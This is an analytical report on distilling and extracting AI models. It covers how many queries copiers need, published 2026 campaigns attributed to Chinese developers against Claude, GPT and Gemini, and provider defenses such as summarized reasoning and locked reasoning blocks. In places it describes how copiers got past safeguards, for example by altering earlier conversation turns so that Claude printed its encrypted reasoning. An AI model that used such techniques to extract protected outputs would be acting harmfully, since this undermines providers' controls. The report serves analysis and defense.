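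The teacher made a large difference. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B each learned from 17,000 examples, but Bespoke-32B had a much stronger teacher and scored 20 points higher on AIME. Sky-T1 did slightly worse on MATH500 than Qwen did with no extra training.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples. Their student learned from 817 problems with detailed solutions, and scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. They compare this with 6.5% and 59.2% for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as much data. But their student also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had scored 26.7% on AIME in Muennighoff and colleagues' table, so the 817 examples added about 30 points on AIME, less than the student's 50-point lead over the earlier model.

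### Abilities the student already had

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples were enough because Qwen's pretraining data already contained a lot of reasoning, and the thousand traces only activated the ability to reason. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of math problems when it works slowly and checks its steps, but only 20% when it answers quickly. If it works slowly one time in ten, it solves 26% overall. A student that learns to work slowly every time will solve 80% without learning any new mathematics.

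Two details of the experiment fit this explanation. The student improved even though only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the final set of 1,000 were correct. It could still have learned from the incorrect ones how to set out a problem, try an approach and check the result. Controlling the length of the student's reasoning added another 6.7 points on AIME without any new examples. One way to do this was to prevent the student from ending its reasoning and add the word "Wait", which often made it recheck its work.

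Muennighoff and colleagues also had the original Qwen answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but these answers were still less accurate than s1's. So the training improved the student in a way that repeated attempts could not, even if it taught the student little mathematics.

Ye and colleagues give a similar explanation for LIMO, arguing that the number of examples needed depends less on the difficulty of the task than on how much knowledge the student model already has and how well the examples demonstrate what to do. They note that Llama 2 was pretrained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, whereas Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says the s1 result reveals that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights, but Muennighoff and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis.

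Pretraining could also have helped if the data included test questions. This is possible for the 2024 AIME, which took place more than six months before the release of Qwen2.5. Muennighoff and colleagues filtered their own examples to remove questions that overlapped with the tests, but they couldn't do the same for Qwen's pretraining data.

This explanation also reconciles s1 with the false-promise study, because in both cases fine-tuning drew on what the student had learned in pretraining. LLaMA lacked much of ChatGPT's factual knowledge, and 150 million tokens of conversation couldn't supply it. Qwen already had much of the mathematics it needed, so a thousand demonstrations of how to use it helped a lot.

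### Why a thousand examples doesn't buy a frontier model

Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples but sent Gemini far more than 1,000 queries. They collected 59,029 questions and got a reasoning trace and an answer for every one before choosing which to keep, so they used about 59 queries per training example.

They needed the extra data to select good questions. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked from 50 subject areas, favoring questions on which Gemini had written long traces. Running the Qwen test first would have avoided roughly half of the Gemini queries, but they would still have needed traces for the remaining questions to select by length. Ye and colleagues selected their 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions. As part of the filtering, they had DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models repeatedly attempt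 the problems that remained after an easier test.

Choosing the training questions at random gave a worse student. The next table compares training sets drawn from the same 59,000 questions, with the same limit on thinking time.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for variety alone | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
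| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full set offers no substantial gain over the selected thousand examples. The MATH500 results are good evidence for this, with a 95% interval for the difference of −2.6 to +2.2 points. On AIME the interval is −13.3 to +20.0 points, so the test was too small to rule out a large benefit from the other 58,000 examples.

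The improvement was also narrow. With controlled thinking time, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a commercial model from 2024, by 12 points on AIME and 7.5 on MATH500, but o1-preview was ahead by almost 14 points on the science questions. None of the three tests covers writing, conversation or long coding tasks, which make up much of what people use a general assistant for.

The scores also don't show that s1 reasons like Gemini. On AIME, s1 scored 56.7% and Gemini scored 60.0%, so the two could have given the same answer on anywhere from 17% to 97% of the problems.

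Most of the training behind s1 also happened before the copying began. s1 started from Qwen, which Alibaba had pretrained on trillions of tokens and released for free. If the target can do things that no free model comes close to doing, the student has less existing ability for a small set of examples to activate.

### Hundreds of thousands of examples

DeepSeek used many more answers to distill its own model, which it could query without limit. It trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek generated several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, so the teacher produced more answers than were used to train the students.

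The 32-billion-weight student reached 72.6% on AIME, compared with 63.3% for Bespoke-32B, which had the same teacher. The extra 9.3 points took 47 times as many examples, and the student was still 7 points behind R1 on AIME and 9 behind on science. R1's answers still helped a lot. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on AIME.

OpenThoughts, an open research project, showed in 2025 that larger training sets can continue to improve smaller students. Its developers ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and answers, then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1.2 million examples. The model scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, 15.3 points above R1's distilled model of the same size. The teacher was QwQ-32B, which is smaller than R1. The developers also found it useful to sample as many as 16 answers to the same question,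 so 1.2 million examples can come from a much smaller set of questions.

The gain over R1's student shows that larger sets can help when the developer also chooses the examples carefully, so the s1 result, in which 59,000 examples did little better than 1,000, isn't a general limit. We can't credit the gain to the extra 400,000 examples alone, because the questions and the teacher were also different.

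The number of examples, like the number of queries, is a poor measure of the amount of text. Griot, Scotti and Abraham collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large open teachers, then had other models shorten them to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length. Shortening traces after collecting them reduces training time but not the number of queries.

Work in 2026 has moved from competition problems to agents. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, to teach Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion weights. The student's score rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, which tests whether an agent can complete everyday tasks in simulated apps.

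The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can get and how much computing power is available for training. Companies trying to match a leading model seem to want far more than a thousand answers. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to a single campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

### Full reasoning traces and summaries

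If a student learns mainly from the working, it should matter how much of the working the copier can see. Muennighoff and colleagues could read Gemini's traces because Google showed them at the time. Google soon hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Many providers now return a summary instead. A summary might keep the successful steps but leave out the failed attempts and checks, which are part of what s1 seems to have learned from.

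Anthropic has measured how much difference this makes. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) describes efforts to reduce the data that copiers can collect from Claude. 许's Chinese news report on the announcement, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives the test results. Both students learned from Claude Opus 4.8.

| What the student learned from | SWE-bench Verified | Problems solved, out of 500 |
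|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning traces | 80.4% | 402 |
| Summarized traces | 71.8% | 359 |

The student with full traces solved 43 more problems and failed 30% fewer. With 500 problems, a gap this large is unlikely to come from luck in which problems the test included, though differences between training runs could account for some of it.

Neither score shows how much the student learned from Claude, because that depends on what the student could do beforehand. Kopiczko and colleagues' student ended far lower, at 28%, but it started at 3%, so nearly all of its ability on the test came from the training.

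OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a similar comparison in November, using coding and defensive security tasks. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after both had some light reinforcement learning. O'Shei ranks the two methods but gives no scores, so this supports the direction of Anthropic's result but not its size.

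The advantage of full traces may not last through heavier training. In experiments with small student models and mathematics problems, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning can remove much of the gap (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

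## Query counts in the 2026 campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini

In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI published counts of queries that they believe other developers sent to their models to train competing ones. The companies can see the queries and answers but not what the developers did with them. In the experiments described so far, by contrast, researchers built the substitutes themselves and could test them.

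The first count appeared on 12 February in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February and wrote to two US senators about Alibaba on 10 June. Freifeld (2026) reported on that letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, contains the largest counts, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, contains the most recent.

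| Published | Target | Attributed to | Period | Count | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini | nobody named | not given | over 100,000 prompts | reasoning in languages other than English |
| February | Claude | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 exchanges | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| February | Claude | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
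| February | Claude | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |
| June | Claude | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | over 28.8 million | not reported |
| September | Claude | Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | reasoning, long agent tasks, software engineering, chip-level code |
| September | Claude | Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | reasoning |
| September | Claude | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning |
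| September | Claude | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | reasoning, cybersecurity |
| September | Claude | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | conversation, coding |
| September | GPT | partly to people working for Moonshot | 24–25 July | 16,000 prompts | reasoning |

The five September counts for Claude add up to about 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them attributed to Alibaba. The February counts total 16.5 million and cover only earlier periods, so the two sets don't overlap and together come to about 206 million.

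The totals don't show which campaign was the most intense, because they cover very different periods. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges took place over three months, an average of 250,000 a day, while DeepSeek's 12.1 million took place over two weeks, or about 860,000 a day. The February counts have no dates, so they don't show how fast either company's use of Claude grew.

OpenAI's 16,000 prompts are also only part of a campaign. The company first saw the activity in early July and stopped it on 28 July, by which time the number of suspicious users had risen from 4,000 to 15,000.

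Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. In February, it based them on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, and it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. OpenAI's attribution is weaker. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no evidence for linking a "core cluster" of the activity to Moonshot and wasn't sure all the activity was related.

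Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters's requests for comment in June (Freifeld) or September (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but the article includes no reply.

### The two counts for Alibaba

Anthropic's June and September counts for Alibaba can't be added together, because both cover 1 May to 5 June. The total from 22 April to the end of July is between 151 million exchanges, if all 28.8 million in the June count took place after April, and 180 million, if they all took place in April. If the exchanges in the June count were spread evenly over time, about 5.8 million took place before May and the total is about 157 million.

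The two counts imply that traffic rose sharply. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all the exchanges in it fell within the 36 days that both counts cover, 122 million would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or 2.2 million a day. Anthropic puts the busiest day at nearly 3 million, so traffic would have had to average about three-quarters of its peak for eight weeks.

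Anthropic may have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter. Its September report doesn't mention the June count, so the rise from 28.8 million to 151 million could reflect a growing campaign, better detection or both.

### Exchanges per account

Dividing the counts by the number of accounts gives very different results for different campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
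|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16.5 million | 24,000 | 690 | unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| OpenAI's campaign, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

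On Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent an average of one request every 100 seconds over 24 hours. A person couldn't keep typing at that rate all day, but a single coding agent can easily make that many calls. At the other extreme, two prompts a day would look like light personal use.

The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much data a copier collected. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. Ten thousand accounts would send 20,000 prompts a day at the rate in the July campaign against OpenAI, but 8.6 million at the rate of Alibaba's busiest day. Companies can also share accounts. Anthropic found that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

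### Tokens and list prices

The cost depends mostly on how long the exchanges were, which none of the companies has said. An exchange is probably a single call to the model, because Anthropic's September report describes the Xiaomi campaign as more than 400,000 "requests" in one place and over 400,000 "exchanges" in another. A thirty-step agent session would then count as about thirty exchanges.

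The next table applies the Claude Sonnet 4.5 prices given earlier ($3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens) to three assumed lengths of query and answer. A short answer (500 tokens in, 200 out) costs 0.45 cents, a worked solution (1,000 in, 4,000 out) 6.3 cents, and an agent step (50,000 in, 2,000 out) 18 cents.

| Campaign | Exchanges | All short answers | All worked solutions | All agent steps |
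|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | $675 | $9,450 | $27,000 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | $15,300 | $214,000 | $612,000 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | $58,500 | $819,000 | $2.3 million |
| Alibaba, May–July | 151 million | $680,000 | $9.5 million | $27 million |
| All five September counts | 190 million | $855,000 | $12 million | $34 million |

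The assumed length of an exchange changes the price by a factor of 40, and the number of tokens by even more. Alibaba's exchanges would contain about 106 billion tokens if they were all short answers, 755 billion if they were all worked solutions and 7.9 trillion if they were all agent steps. However, 96% of the tokens in an agent step are input. Claude's output, which a student model learns to reproduce, would come to 30 billion, 604 billion and 302 billion tokens respectively.

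Short answers are the least likely of the three for Alibaba, since Anthropic says it wanted reasoning traces and long agent tasks. A US government advisory suggests shorter exchanges. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the NSA, CISA and FBI, puts the amount taken from American models since late 2024 at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which sounds like roughly a thousand tokens each. But the wording is too loose for a calculation. Alibaba's exchanges alone would exceed 100 billion tokens even if all of them were short.

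These are list prices, and the copiers may have paid much more or much less. The September campaigns mainly targeted Opus models, which cost more than Sonnet. At $5 and $25 per million tokens, for example, every figure in the table would be two-thirds higher. But providers usually charge less for input repeated from one call to the next, which would lower the cost of the agent steps. The three agencies say the companies saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk, and Anthropic says some of the access was paid for with stolen cards.

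DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model gave a training cost of $5.6 million. In their advisory, the agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. If that cost is the price of the queries, Anthropic's February count supports the objection only weakly. Even if priced as agent steps, the 150,000 exchanges would add $27,000, or half a percent, to the reported figure. That count covers only Claude, though, and DeepSeek may have sent many more queries to other models. The objection is stronger if the true cost is what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself, which could be far more.

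### What the exchanges were for

The exchange counts are harder to interpret because only some exchanges produced one training example each. Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning traces into training data for three versions of its Qwen models, but the totals also include several other uses.

In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. The grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a student model generates many answers and training favors the ones that score well. Each grading exchange may return only a few words, and the student can learn from the grades without seeing any of Claude's own answers.

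Most of Zhipu's exchanges seem to have produced no new solutions. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to the company and found that most of them were used to clean up text it had already collected. If Zhipu collected a reasoning trace in one exchange and tidied it in another, that single training example counts as two exchanges. In a separate campaign, Zhipu collected answers from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Those exchanges count toward the Claude total, although Zhipu was copying the other model.

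Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, according to Anthropic. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or almost 30,000 a day, which is about an eighth of its average daily traffic for May to July. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba used Claude for ordinary engineering and research, such as building environments for reinforcement learning.

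These factors make the counts larger than the number of training examples, but one exchange can also produce more than one example. Anthropic reported in February that companies used Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. If Claude writes 10,000 tasks, one per exchange, and the student attempts each 64 times, the 10,000 exchanges lead to 640,000 attempts.

The totals also leave out data that companies obtained without querying Claude themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a resale service for American models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Anthropic gives no count for either, so in its September report it accuses seven companies but counts exchanges for only five. Lawfare describes the logs from unofficial resellers as a by-product of a market that exists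 to serve paying Chinese customers. Those customers may not have intended to train a model, as with the people whose ChatGPT conversations were used for Vicuna, so it isn't obvious which company their exchanges should count against.

### Detected, not needed

The counts measure the traffic that a company noticed and could attribute, which may be much more or much less than a copy requires. Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer. The true traffic could also be larger than the counts, which leave out any campaign a company hasn't found.

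Some of the exchanges failed to get what the copier wanted. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google recognized the Gemini campaign while it was happening and protected the model's full reasoning. The 100,000 prompts are therefore a count of attempts, and the copier may have received only summaries or final answers. Anthropic says one company sent over 12,000 test requests for Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority failed. A researcher reporting a query budget would also include failed queries, but would report how good the copy was.

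A campaign may also run long because the target model keeps changing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Its 13 million exchanges therefore include answers from at least two versions of Claude. A company that starts collecting again with each release will keep adding to its total, even if each round needs no more answers than the last.

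Neither of Anthropic's reports gives any student model's rate of agreement with Claude, or its test scores with and without the collected data. The finished models' scores can't isolate the effect of Claude's data, because those models learned from much more than Claude. According to the US advisory, DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and MiniMax used both Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model. Each company also did its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a Qwen model gives the same answer as Claude to a coding problem, it may have learned the answer from Claude or another teacher, or both models may just be right.

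### How much distillation explains

The three US agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of the six accused companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models, since a company with cheap access might collect far more than it could use.

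The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025, though it could have used both models to train later versions. The discrepancy doesn't refute the accusation, but it makes the advisory less reliable about which models DeepSeek used to train each of its own.

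Other supporters of the accusation are more cautious. Anthropic says that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for that progress. It also cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies come close to American performance with far less computing power. "Part" could mean a tenth or nine-tenths, and Just Security accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

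Just Security cites estimates that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, yet Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average since 2023. Distillation could explain why the lag isn't longer, but so could better engineering, or the smuggled chips and foreign data centers that the same article describes. The seven-month lag is what remains after the combined effect of these factors, so it can't be used to estimate how much distillation contributed.

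CNAS argues that the benefit accumulates, because each generation of American models that Chinese developers distill lets them "lock in gains". A model improved this way can help build the next one. MiniMax, for example, has said that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If the benefit does accumulate, a single campaign could have a larger effect than the student's test scores capture, but that effect would be even harder to measure.

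The February count for DeepSeek is the best evidence for the opposite view. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into its own smaller models. Anthropic reported less than a fifth as many exchanges, and some of those were for grading. If that was all DeepSeek took, Claude is unlikely to account for most of its progress. But even a small number of examples can have a large effect, since 1,000 reasoning traces nearly doubled s1's score on a mathematics competition. This argument is also much weaker for DeepSeek's more recent models, because Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks.

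Under the three assumptions about length, Claude generated between 30 billion and 604 billion tokens for Alibaba from May to July. Meta used about 2 trillion to pretrain Llama 2 in 2023, and developers now use many times more, so Claude's answers would be a small part of a current Qwen model's training data. But fine-tuning needs much less text than pretraining, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude are nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Claude's answers could therefore have had a large effect on how Qwen handles long coding tasks while adding little to its general knowledge.

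The companies that publish these counts also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, which it already supported, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI has called on Congress to pass legislation and tighten export controls. This is a reason to want the underlying records, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without permission. Fortune (2026) described the February accusations as part of a long-running debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. The charge of hypocrisy concerns whether the companies have the right to complain, and would apply equally however much distillation had contributed.

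A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and keep everything else the same. Alibaba or DeepSeek could do this with its own models. Anthropic could only approximate this, by using an open model.

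## How the budgets compare and why they go out of date

The main published query budgets range from two to more than five billion. The table lists them in order of size. Where the result is an accuracy, the target model's own accuracy follows it.

| Target | Study | Answers | What the copier held | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any linear scorer | Otto and colleagues, 2026 | One counterfactual, one label | Nothing | 2 | Exact copy (proved) |
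| Income scorer, logistic regression | Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Probabilities | Type of model | 109 | 100% agreement |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Jagielski and colleagues, 2019 | Probabilities | All the training pictures, unlabelled | 250 | 88.0% accuracy (target 95.75%) |
| GPT-4.1 on medical exams | Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Text | Llama-3.1 8B | About 500 | 62.0% accuracy (target 75.5%) |
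| Income scorer, neural network | Aïvodji and colleagues, 2020 | Counterfactuals | Real records | 1,000 | 94.9% agreement |
| Loan-risk decision tree | Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Confidence scores | Nothing | 1,150 | 100% agreement |
| Sentiment classifier | Krishna and colleagues, 2019 | Probabilities | BERT, Wikipedia text | 6,700 | 89.6% accuracy (target 93.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Oliynyk and colleagues, 2025 | Labels | CIFAR-10 pictures | 45,000 | 93.4% agreement |
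| CIFAR-10 classifier | Oliynyk and colleagues, 2025 | Labels | Generated pictures | 45,000 | 77.3% agreement |
| Gemini 2.0 on a math competition | Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025 | Reasoning traces | Qwen2.5-32B | 59,000 | 50.0% accuracy (target 60.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | Probabilities | ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | 94.4% accuracy (target 95.0%) |
| Digit classifier, 12,500 weights | Jagielski and colleagues, 2019 | Full numerical outputs | No pictures | 150,000 | 100% agreement on test digits |
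| CIFAR-10 classifier | Older method in Oliynyk and colleagues' review | Labels | No pictures | 8 million | 87.9% accuracy |
| Last layer of OpenAI's Babbage | Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024 | Some log-probabilities | Nothing | Under 40 million | The layer, up to an unknown matrix |
| Claude, campaign attributed to Alibaba | Anthropic, 2026 | Text, some reasoning | Its own Qwen models | 151 million | Unknown |
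| Digit classifier, 13,472 weights | Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026 | Labels | No pictures | 5.3 billion | 98.5% agreement on random inputs |

An exact copy takes enough answers to determine every unknown number in the target, such as the 109 in the income scorer or the 12,500 weights in the 2019 digit classifier. The number of queries needed to train a substitute isn't tied to the number of weights in this way, because the copier doesn't try to find them. Image classifiers usually have at least hundreds of thousands of weights, but 250 queries were enough to train a substitute that labelled almost nine in ten pictures correctly.

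The information in each answer sets a lower limit on the budget for an exact copy. A label from a two-class model carries at most one bit, so determining a weight to one part in a billion takes at least 30 labels (2³⁰ is about a billion). With only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 queries per unknown on average, which is the same order of magnitude.

Ito, Miura and Todo's attack used far more queries than the theoretical lower bound. Storing 13,472 weights at 16 bits each takes about 216,000 bits. At 3.3 bits per label, about 65,000 labels could in principle hold that much information, but the attack used 5.3 billion, about 80,000 times as many. This doesn't prove that an attack that needs fewer queries exists, but the high count probably has more to do with the current method than with the difficulty of the problem.

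The copier's prior knowledge accounts for the widest spread in the table. A copier that had the target's own training pictures used 250 queries to reach 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one with no pictures needed eight million, or 32,000 times as many, to reach 87.9%. Some of that difference arises because the first copier received probabilities and the second received only labels.

The budget also depends on how much agreement counts as success, because the last few points take the most queries. With CIFAR-10 pictures, Oliynyk and colleagues' substitute had passed 80% agreement by 1,000 queries but was still short of 93% at 20,000, so requiring 93% instead of 80% makes the budget more than 20 times larger. This kind of training might never reach 99% agreement, however many queries it uses, since even Jagielski and colleagues' exact repeat of a target's training fell well short of that.

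### Rules of thumb in security guides

Security guides tend to give one range for all kinds of model. Balsamo calls 1,000 to 10,000 queries typical, and Dreadnode's fraud demonstration used a few hundred. Jiang (2026) writes in *DistillGuard*, a comparison of defenses against distillation, that an attacker can replicate a language model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars. In its 2025 list of security risks for language-model applications, which many companies use as a checklist, OWASP recommends limiting requests and hiding log-probabilities but doesn't give a number of queries.

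Balsamo's range fits small classifiers when the copier has suitable inputs. The loan-risk tree, the sentiment classifier and the CIFAR-10 copies made with 1,000 to 10,000 suitable pictures all fall within it. The range is ten times too high for a linear scorer that returns exact probabilities, and hundreds of times too low for a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns labels to a copier with no pictures or image generator. No known experiment supports Balsamo's figure for fraud detectors.

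The price in Jiang's rule is realistic. MapSteal's answers from GPT-4.1 cost about a cent each, so 5,000 answers would cost about $50. But the experiments don't support the word "replicate", since 500 answers typically closed only about half the gap between a small model and GPT-4.1.

Rules that scale the number of queries with the target work better. A linear model that returns exact probabilities can provably be copied with one query per unknown parameter. For image classifiers, a range of 0.01 to 1 query per training example covers most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, but it fails when the copier generates every image from scratch. No experiment supports any range for copying an entire frontier assistant.

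### Answers that contain less

Even a well-supported budget applies only to the interface that the copier used. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which proposes its own defense, notes that the threat of copying gives providers a reason to hide token probabilities, summarize reasoning traces and restrict access in other ways, and providers have done all three. Log-probabilities became scarcer after researchers used them to recover models' last layers. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI returns only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and that Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4.

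Inputs have also become more limited. Earlier Claude models let customers write the first words of the model's answer, a feature called prefill, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek still offers it. A budget measured with prefill on an older Claude model therefore might not apply to a newer one, even if the two were otherwise equally hard to copy.

Some changes are invisible to customers. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, showed that the company's interface could silently add fake tool definitions to a session's instructions. A student model trained on such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

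Jiang measured how much several such changes hurt a student. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already capable open model. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts once (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in coding and 4,000 general instructions), altered them in nine ways, and trained a new student on each altered set. Since every student had the same budget and the same original answers, any difference between students came from the alteration or from chance in training.

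Most of the alterations had very little effect. Across nine alterations and three tests, only one of the 27 results fell by more than 7%. When another model paraphrased every answer as freely as possible, the student scored 69.4% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% with unaltered answers. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its coding score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, probably by chance.

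The exception was removing the working, so that the answer to a math problem was just a number. The student's MATH-500 score fell to 31.4%, but its coding score didn't fall. A program already contains the steps of its solution, so removing the explanation around it takes away much less. The same interface change can therefore make an old budget for copying math skill out of date without affecting the one for coding skill.

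The drop to 31.4% may exaggerate how much knowledge the missing steps would have passed on. A student trained on thousands of answers alone also learns to answer without reasoning first, which could damage its existing skills. When Anthropic tested students trained on summarized reasoning traces instead of none, the loss was much smaller: 43 coding problems out of 500. Jiang's teacher and student also come from the same family of models, and Jiang tested only the simplest copier, who sends each prompt once and trains on the response.

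Two customers of the same model can now have different interfaces. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, explains that Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with each new message so that Claude can continue its work. Some customers had got Claude to print the blocks' contents by altering the earlier part of the conversation. The interface now returns an error if anything before a block has changed.

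On Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, this check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. Two researchers, one with an account from July and one with an account from September, could therefore send identical prompts to Opus 5.5 on the same day and correctly report different budgets. On several models, Anthropic has also tied each block to the account that created it, so reasoning collected by a banned account is less useful to a new one.

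These changes also cause problems for ordinary customers. Many developers shorten old messages to save money or change an agent's tools partway through a task, and both can now trigger the error. Developers can have the interface drop the affected blocks instead, but Claude then loses the reasoning in them and may write many more tokens to replace it.

### New versions of the target

A copy reproduces the target as it was when it answered the queries. Owners retrain their fraud detectors, which then differ from earlier copies. Language models can also change while the name on the interface stays the same.

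In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, although the company had not changed the model. Anthropic reported that in the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a different length of conversation. A copier who collected answers during that hour would have trained on answers from both groups of servers and could not have known it from the model's name.

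The best-known measurement is an older one from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Two models with those accuracies can agree on at most 67% of the questions, so even a perfect copy of the March version would have disagreed with the June version on at least 33%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou partly attribute the fall to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. This was one of the largest changes they found, and a copy would have gone less out of date on most other tasks.

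When a provider improves the target, an old copy keeps its task accuracy but agrees less often with the new version. A copier who wants to match the new version has to collect responses from it, as MiniMax apparently did with Claude.

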